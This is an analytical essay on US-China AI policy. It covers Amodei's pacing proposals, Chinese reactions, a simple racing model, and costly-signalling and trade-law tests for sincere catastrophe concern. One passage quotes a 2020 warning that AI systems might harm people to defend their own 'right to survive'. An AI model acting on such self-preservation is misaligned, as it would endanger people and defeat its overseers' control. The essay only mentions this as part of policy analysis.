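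The China passages limit how much American companies should slow down. According to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), Amodei wants any slowdown to be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore repeats the May paper's requests on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation. Yet he also writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News reports.

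Amodei thinks American companies can slow down alone until they have used up their lead. This is more flexible than the common American argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out that argument in order to question it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, asks much more of American companies but does not change his position on China. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He restates the international step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomes the incident hotline that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. He still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow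 authoritarian states to build AI first" and partly because he thinks companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

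| Text | Asked of American companies | To be denied to China | Cooperation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2028*, May 2026 | No slowdown; shared information about distillation | Chips, chipmaking equipment, copying of American models | Safety talks with Chinese experts, from a position of strength |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, common standards, limits on the rate of progress | The same | Global coordination as far as possible, with verification |
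| Part 2, November 2026 | The same, with legal duties and a speed limit | Export controls stay | Coordination with China on safety; supports the hotline |

### What the Chinese critics read correctly

The Foreign Ministry's brief response to the September essay warned against "fear-mongering" but did not accuse Amodei of lying. The Global Times editorial went further, calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and, in essence, a "Cold War playbook" for AI, as quoted by ABC News. The Chinese text in Beijing Daily nevertheless conceded that AI might escape control.

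Reports differ on whether China's Commerce Ministry also criticized the essay. Stan (2026) writes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, instead links the ministry's remarks that week to an advisory in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation. The ministry called those accusations groundless and said Washington wanted a monopoly of the AI industry. If the Associated Press is right, the ministry was responding to the US government rather than to a company's chief executive.

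The Global Times also interviewed three researchers, whose criticisms were more precise than those in its editorial. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepts that China's cooperation is needed but advocates restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

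Xiang and Xiao are right on the facts. Liu also has a point, since Anthropic gains political importance whenever officials accept its account of the stakes. Western critics have raised the commercial question too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown might keep the companies in their current order, with Anthropic at the front.

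The inference that safety is only a pretext is weaker. Amodei is open about wanting to hold China back, and Shultz quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Safety talk can't be hiding an aim that he states in the same essay. It could still make the aim more respectable, which is a subtler version of the pretext claim. But he didn't need to propose audits and speed limits for American companies, including his own, to do that, and the May paper argued for chip controls without them.

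American hawks did not treat the essay as a plan to beat China either. Trump played down calls for a slowdown the next day, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Trump's response also makes it hard to treat Amodei's proposal as American policy, though Anthropic and much of Washington agree on chip exports.

### DeepSeek's engineers and the fear of Anthropic

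Chinese engineers responded more angrily than the Foreign Ministry did. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a 13 September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Liu imagined one future in which AI frees everyone from want and another in which a few companies keep the best systems for a tiny minority. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

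The post spread widely, and prominent Chinese outlets covered it sympathetically. Commenters on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two popular Chinese platforms, called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or said that Amodei's warnings were stale alarmism. Earlier in the year, Chinese technology media had covered him much more favorably. Commenters on a viral post are a poor sample of engineers, and DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. Zhang nonetheless sees a group with close ties to American researchers starting to conclude that anti-Chinese ideology is their only motive.

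She thinks this conclusion is mistaken and comes partly from how Chinese readers look for motives. Political analysts in Beijing, she says, study balance sheets and polls, expect a coordinated plot, and overlook conviction and infighting. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese acquaintance who had long worked around AI that Amodei simply believes democracy is better than authoritarianism and that AI will bring enormous power, and that the case for export controls follows from those beliefs. The acquaintance found this almost too simple to believe.

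Zhang's account makes sincerity plausible but doesn't prove it or make the policy any less hostile from a Chinese engineer's point of view. Liu's reasoning is very close to Amodei's. He dislikes the race, expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year, and stays in it because other companies would carry on without him. He also thinks the outcome depends on who has the most advanced AI. Each could cite the other as a reason to keep building, even though Liu wants the best AI supplied openly and cheaply to everyone and Amodei wants to deny China the means to catch up.

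### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The argument that a lead makes AI safer is older than Anthropic's paper. Leopold Aschenbrenner made it in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his "Situational Awareness", where he wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too." Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe unless its developers take time to test it and make it safe.
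2. Developers with a rival close behind will not take that time.
3. Denying China chips and access to American models gives American developers a longer lead.
4. American developers will spend the extra time on safety.
5. The policy does not make China so hostile, or so hurried, that the danger rises by more than the extra time reduces it.
6. Therefore, denying China chips and models makes a catastrophe less likely.

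Competition among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can push them into early releases even if every Chinese company is two years behind, so a national lead relieves only part of the pressure. Amodei's proposal for coordination among companies in democracies addresses the rest, but the May paper contains no comparable proposal.

Anthropic's May paper also leaves out any commitment to use the lead for safety. In its preferred future for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months "and growing", but a laboratory's lead shrinks if it uses that lead to slow down. The September essay fills this gap. Amodei hopes that slowing down might give safety work "even an extra year or two", about the length of the lead that Anthropic had proposed in May. The May paper cited estimates that American models were "at least several months ahead". Unless the lead was already a year or more, Amodei's own rule would not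 let American companies take that much extra time until the lead grew or China slowed down as well. So the restrictions on China are part of the safety plan, and Chinese critics are right to treat them as central to it.

The two texts also conflict over what the lead is for. Suppose American laboratories are 18 months ahead and spend 12 of those months on safety work. Their lead would shrink to six months just when Amodei's plan would need Beijing's help to slow down any further. According to the May paper, however, talks go best from a large lead. Washington can't use the same months for safety work and keep them as leverage. Tighter chip controls might restore some of the lost lead, but would provoke China again during the talks.

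Critics of the policy think that drawback is serious. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a response to the May paper, the George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily produces safer AI. He expects stricter chip controls to undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments rely on features built into chips to check how others use them. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

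Ding also doubts the urgency. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the paper now expects it by 2028. Ding's research on earlier technologies suggests that armies and economies take decades to absorb them, which would make a lead of a year or two much less valuable. That evidence is useful on military adoption but less relevant to an AI system that escapes control inside a laboratory, which could do damage before any army adopted it. Ding also wrote before the acceleration and the break-in that changed Amodei's mind.

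In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) suggests that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing feel it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation about Chinese leaders' choices, but a safety argument has to count such dangers too. Bauschard also finds it contradictory to fear that AI will escape human control and then assume it will obey Beijing. This criticism is less fair to Amodei, who warns separately that Chinese projects might lose control of AI and that they might keep control and use it for conquest.

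A small model shows how a lead and hostility pull against each other. It has two teams that can trade safety for speed, much like the model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues that Ding cites. Let Δ be the leader's advantage and s the leader's level of precaution, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions cost speed one for one, so the follower can overtake by keeping its own precautions just below s − Δ. The follower values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the leader's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. Overtaking is worth it to the follower only if

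s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader's level of caution can therefore reach Δ/e before the follower has a reason to cut corners and overtake. With an advantage (Δ) of 0.3 and hostility (e) of 0.6, that limit is 0.5. If the advantage grows to 0.4 at the same hostility, the limit rises to about 0.67. But if the measures that produced the larger advantage also raise hostility to 1, the limit falls to 0.4, and the race is more dangerous than before.

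Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China, and the model assumes that each side knows how far ahead the other is. In the model's terms, the disagreement is over whether chip controls lengthen the lead by proportionally more than they increase hostility. Anthropic assumes they do, while its critics expect the opposite. The result Ding quotes from Armstrong and colleagues is about adding teams to a race, not widening the gap between them, so it doesn't settle the question. The anger around Liu's post is some evidence of rising hostility among engineers, but Trump and Xi set up their incident channel within two weeks of the post, despite years of chip controls.

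### The employees' statement

In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement asking for an international effort. Amodei seems to have taken the phrase "pacing the frontier" from their campaign. But international coordination comes last in his plan, and American companies can complete the first two steps without China.

An international effort does not require the United States to be ahead. A Chinese official could accept an invitation to join one without accepting American leadership, which is much harder with Anthropic's offer of talks from a position of strength. The employees' request also shows that people can fear advanced AI without demanding a national lead. Anthropic demands one because it adds a judgement about the Chinese Communist Party. Someone who shares its fear of AI can reject that judgement or think that chip controls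 are the wrong response.

The statement counts against the belief of some Chinese engineers that American AI researchers care only about beating China, because it came from inside the companies those engineers distrust. It is weaker evidence about the companies' policies, since employees can't commit their employers, let alone Washington. Many employees also own shares that might hold their value better in a slower race. An international effort to slow down would also face the problem Amodei raises, that each side would need a way to check that the other's laboratories had slowed down.

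## Tests for telling rule-setting ambition from concern about catastrophe

Scholars of international relations and trade lawyers have long had to infer governments' motives from their conduct, the scholars to judge when a government can believe a rival's friendly gestures, and the lawyers to judge when a health rule is really meant to protect local producers. Their methods suggest five questions about any AI policy that a government justifies by the danger of AI. The answers can't prove that the government is sincere, but they help show which policies a fear of catastrophe would explain.

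### Costly signals

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they break their word, for instance by making a promise so publicly that voters will punish a retreat. Or they can sink costs by spending money upfront, for instance to mobilise troops. A government could tie its hands on AI by publicly promising to limit its own country's laboratories, or sink costs by building an expensive testing institute.

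Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds installment costs, which a government commits itself to pay over time, and reducible costs, which it can partly recover by doing what it signalled. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. A testing institute has some reducible costs, because its results help offset the expense for a government that wants to find dangerous capabilities but are of little use to one that is pretending.

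But a large sacrifice alone doesn't show sincerity. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal is credible only if sending it would hurt a dishonest sender. American chip controls fail that test, since a government that cared only about holding China back would accept Nvidia's lost sales as readily as one that feared catastrophe.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that two trustworthy governments can reassure each other if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Kydd applies this idea to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who promised in 1988 to cut half a million troops without demanding cuts in return, which a leader planning an attack would have been unlikely to do.

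Yoder thinks reassurance is harder than making a threat believable, partly because one act can serve several aims. China's push for control of the South China Sea might be about natural resources, national identity, military power or shipping routes, and the United States cares much more about some of these than others. A government with hostile aims will attribute its unfriendly acts to whichever aim the other side minds least. A Western government with such aims would say its AI rules were about safety, since Beijing says it shares that concern, but an honest official would give the same explanation.

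Beijing has reason to discount even a sincere signal from a particular US administration, because the government's intentions and its relative power can both change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Standard models of signalling treat a government's character as fixed, but officials leave office and change their minds, which the paper calls the type shift problem. Its power shift problem is that a country's restraint while rivals are close behind doesn't show how it would behave with an overwhelming lead.

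### The trade-law test for a disguised restriction

Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, lets governments break ordinary trade rules for purposes such as protecting health. Its opening paragraph forbids using this freedom for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or for a "disguised restriction on international trade". According to the WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*, the paragraph goes back to a 1946 complaint from the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg that governments often misused health rules for "indirect protection".

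A case from 1990 shows how the reasoning works. Thailand had banned imported cigarettes on health grounds while its state tobacco monopoly went on selling local ones. The panel hearing the dispute accepted that smoking was a serious danger. It then asked whether Thailand could protect its people in ways that interfered less with trade, and found several: ingredient labels, a ban on harmful additives and a ban on advertising, all applied equally to Thai and foreign brands. The panel therefore found that the import ban was not "necessary", without having to decide whether Thai health officials were lying. Thailand lifted the ban.

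The American dispute over shrimp and sea turtles is closer to AI policy. Shrimp nets drown turtles, so in 1987 the United States ordered its own trawlers in certain waters to fit their nets with a trapdoor that let turtles escape. Shrimpers blockaded American harbours in protest. In 1989 Congress banned shrimp from countries without comparable protection. *US-import prohibition of certain shrimp and shrimp products (1998)* (Musto and Redgwell, 2017) describes how India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. The WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim of saving turtles but ruled against the way Washington had pursued it, partly because American officials had made little serious effort to negotiate turtle agreements beyond one regional treaty. The United States had bound its own industry first, which is good evidence that it sincerely wanted to protect turtles, but it still treated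 foreigners unfairly.

Bartels argues in *The Chapeau of the General Exceptions in the WTO GATT and GATS* that the ban on disguised restrictions is best read as covering measures with both a proper and an improper purpose. That leaves open whether any improper purpose should condemn a measure, or only one that outweighs the proper purpose. Governments often protect the environment and their own industries with the same rule, so the stricter reading would catch many policies.

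A government's defence often fails even when the stated purpose of its measure is respectable. Public Citizen, an American campaign group critical of trade agreements, counts 17 cases in which the defence failed because the measure was not "necessary" or closely enough related to its purpose. Another 12 failed because the government applied the measure in a discriminatory way.

Article XX is only a model of reasoning here. A government would more likely defend chip controls under the agreement's separate security exceptions, which METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists in a guide to the rules. Trade courts also do not rule on summit invitations.

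### Five questions and how to game them

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show. Each of the following tests is fakeable to some degree.

1. Does the measure bind its author's own firms? A government that fears AI should worry about its own laboratories too, especially if they lead the field. It can game the test by requiring only what its companies already do, or by writing rules that mainly burden their smaller competitors.

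2. Is the rival admitted on equal terms? If the danger crosses borders, a frightened government has a reason to want its rival in the room. The easy way to cheat is to invite the rival after settling the text, or to set an entry condition that sounds neutral but that the rival can't meet.

3. Does the content fit the stated danger? A rule against catastrophe should deal with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A government can list these in a preamble and ignore them in the working clauses, or define catastrophe so broadly that a rival's success counts as one. China's approval system for models binds Chinese companies very tightly, but its emphasis on political content means that fear of catastrophe explains only part of it.

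4. Would a less restrictive measure do? Thailand's ban failed here. But a 1991 trade panel, in a report on tuna and dolphins that governments never adopted, observed that the legal conditions apply to the trade measure and not to the level of safety a country chooses. An official who declares that even a tiny risk is unacceptable can reject every milder option.

5. Did the concern exist before the rivalry, and does it survive when it becomes inconvenient? Officials can game the first half by quoting early warnings from people who had no part in the policy. Beijing, for example, could cite Fang Binxing, an architect of China's internet censorship. Wasil and Durgin quote his 2020 warning that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". The second half is harder to fake for long, though a government can keep an office's name and change its work, or the reverse.

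### Six cases

In the table, "yes" always favours concern about the stated danger over a wish to set rules or hold a rival back.

| Case | Binds own firms | Rival on equal terms | Content fits the danger | No milder measure would do | Concern came first and lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley invitation, 2023 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Chip controls, 2022 to 2026 | No | No | Partly | Doubtful | Partly |
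| ITU facial-recognition dispute, 2019 to 2021 | Partly | Yes | Yes, but the danger was repression | Unclear | Yes |
| Safety-institute network, from 2024 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |

Britain's invitation restricted nobody, so there was no milder measure to try. The declaration dealt with misuse and loss of control, and put no limits on any laboratory, British or American. China signed the same text as everyone else, but Britain had drafted it and kept most of the practical work on testing among friendly governments. The last score is neither "yes" nor "no" because ministers stood by the invitation when their own party attacked it, but Britain's later shift from "safety" to "security" makes it harder to judge how durable its concern was.

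Chip controls cost American companies export sales but don't limit how those companies build AI, and they exclude China by design. Advanced chips can train dangerous models, so the controls partly fit a concern about catastrophe, although officials mostly cited weapons and the American lead. For someone worried about misuse, supervised renting would seem milder than a ban, since a data centre can watch for suspicious activity and cut a customer off, while nobody can recall an exported chip. Yet Washington restricted large-scale renting too. It may reply that a data centre can't reliably tell what a customer is training, so "doubtful" is a fairer answer than "no".

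The history of the chip export controls suggests more concern about catastrophe than many Chinese critics assume. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article critical of the race with China, cites WIRED reporting that traces the key work on the controls to a small group of officials. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford University. The article also describes a belief in Biden's circle that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. That fear is also sincere, but it is a fear of China winning, and it would remain even if AI were perfectly controllable. Any concern about catastrophe did not prevent the 2025 decision to allow sales of the H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue.

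At the ITU, where China was a full member, European governments objected to a Chinese draft. They were worried about repression, and storing racial data could contribute to it. Ending the project placed no limits on anyone, but the EU's AI Act later restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places, so most of the objectors accepted a related limit at home. Deleting the clauses on race might have been enough, but the filings are not public, so it is unclear whether anyone proposed that. European privacy law is decades older than the rivalry with China over AI.

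The network of safety institutes tests mostly American models. Its British and American members published an awkward finding about one of them, but the companies took part voluntarily. China's government is not a member. Members could have admitted Chinese institutions as observers and withheld sensitive results, so the "no" on the test of milder measures is one of the clearer scores. Testing continued after the members removed "safety" from the network's name.

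The Action Plan loosens rules on American companies and, as Transformer notes, discourages states from writing their own. It directs officials to oppose Chinese influence in bodies where China still has a seat. It warns of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but protecting people from these does not require "global dominance", and the plan gives safety less weight than the previous administration did. The plan does poorly on these tests because its stated goal is something else, so the results don't show that anybody lied.

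### Laws that bind American developers

California's SB 53 does best on the tests. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Developers of the most advanced models must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

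The dangers covered by California's AI safety law include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whatever their nationality, and most of the companies that qualify are American. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), these companies must also assess the catastrophic risks of models they use only internally, and they normally send the state a summary every three months. The internal-use rule addresses loss of control well, because a laboratory could lose control of a model before selling it to anyone. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements.

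New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar purpose. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes both laws as applying only to large frontier developers. New York will require these companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The strongest evidence in the states' favour is that California's lawmakers kept pursuing AI safety legislation despite a veto and warnings that it would help China. An earlier and stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models before release. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, Newsom vetoed it, and lawmakers returned the next year with a milder version. If talk of AI safety were only a tool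 for beating China, people who wanted to beat China would have had little reason to fight a safety law.

The laws do not burden developers much, though, so they are weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may redact their published plans to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and Wilson Sonsini adds that a company may propose its own reasonable schedule for the risk summaries. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. A large laboratory that already publishes a safety plan may welcome a law that makes its competitors do the same.

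California's law also has a small link to the contest over standards. Developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards, according to a summary published by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. China has a vote on some of the international standards, so the law could give a little more weight to texts that Chinese experts helped write.

A government can adopt domestic disclosure rules without trusting China, which gives them one advantage as a signal over lifting chip controls. Lifting the controls would be risky for Washington because Beijing might exploit the opening, while disclosure rules cost American companies about the same whatever Beijing does. The weakness of the signal is that California and New York do not make American foreign policy, and the federal government has tried to discourage laws like theirs.

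### The separation argument

One test is whether safety warnings and efforts to write the rules without China appear together, as they should if the warnings are only a cover. In 2023 Britain warned of catastrophe but included China in the discussion, and in 2025 Washington still wanted to set the rules but played safety down. Governments can evidently do either without the other, so evidence of American ambition is not in itself evidence that safety is a pretext.

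The argument is weaker than it looks because it compares different governments. Neither Britain's conduct in 2023 nor Trump's in 2025 can show what Biden's officials believed. This is the type shift problem, and it makes the sincerity of past officials a poor guide to future policy.

Chinese observers may also group together people whom Americans consider separate. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military writers discussing AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Someone who thinks that way will attach less significance to disagreements between California and Washington, or between Anthropic and the White House.

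Views also differ within one administration and change over time. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Progress since then makes his claim look hasty, and by September 2026 the same administration was setting up a dialogue with China on what it calls super intelligence.

Mixed motives are even harder to separate. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States "set the global standard", and he may well believe it. In 2024 four senators from both parties, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, warned that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, and less sophisticated bad actors" might misuse frontier AI. For anyone who accepts that list, China is both a possible partner in reducing the danger and a possible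 source of it, so no test will cleanly separate that person's ambition to set the rules from their concern about catastrophe.

A more useful test is to ask what would have happened without each motive. Without any fear of catastrophe, Washington would probably still have restricted chips, because it wanted to slow the Chinese military and keep its lead. Without the rivalry, it would have had no reason to single out China. Rivalry is therefore enough to explain the controls. It isn't needed to explain the state laws, which lawmakers could have wanted even if China had no AI industry. Explaining the safety-institute network requires both motives, because the network would have had nothing to test for without the fear of catastrophe, and China would probably have been a member without the rivalry.

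Arguing that concern about catastrophe is separate from rule-setting ambition does not undo the damage that open ambition causes. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

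### How far an invitation should change minds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much a piece of evidence is worth. It works with odds, so a belief of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

An example with invented numbers shows how to test the claim that British ministers' fear of catastrophe in 2023 was a pretext. Assume that ministers who were pretending had a 30 per cent chance of inviting China, because they might still want the prestige of a global summit. Sincere ministers had a 60 per cent chance, because some would have preferred to meet only allies. With these numbers, the invitation halves the odds that the claim is true.

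Britain at least partly excluded China from the second day's meetings, which points the other way. Suppose that, after inviting China, ministers who were only pretending to worry about catastrophe would have held such meetings 80 per cent of the time, and sincere ministers 50 per cent, because sincere ministers also worry about spies. The meetings then multiply the odds of pretence by 1.6.

| Belief in the pretext claim beforehand | After the invitation | After the closed meetings too |
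|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 82 per cent | 88 per cent |

With these numbers, an undecided reader becomes slightly less suspicious and a convinced one hardly changes their mind. Two people can look at the same summit, reason correctly and still disagree almost as much as before. The invitation should change beliefs about Washington even less, because American officials only had to decide whether to attend. If the chance of their attending was 80 per cent if their concern was a pretence and 90 per cent if it was sincere, an undecided reader's suspicion falls only from 50 to 47 per cent.

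It would be a stronger signal if a government accepted legal limits on its own laboratories, with inspectors whom its rival helped to choose. Suppose 30 per cent of sincere governments would accept such limits, but only 5 per cent of those pretending to be concerned. For a reader who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that a government was pretending, acceptance would lower that chance to 14 per cent. Refusal would raise it only to 58 per cent, because most sincere governments would also refuse. Washington and Beijing have not accepted such limits, but this is only weak evidence that either is lying about its fear.
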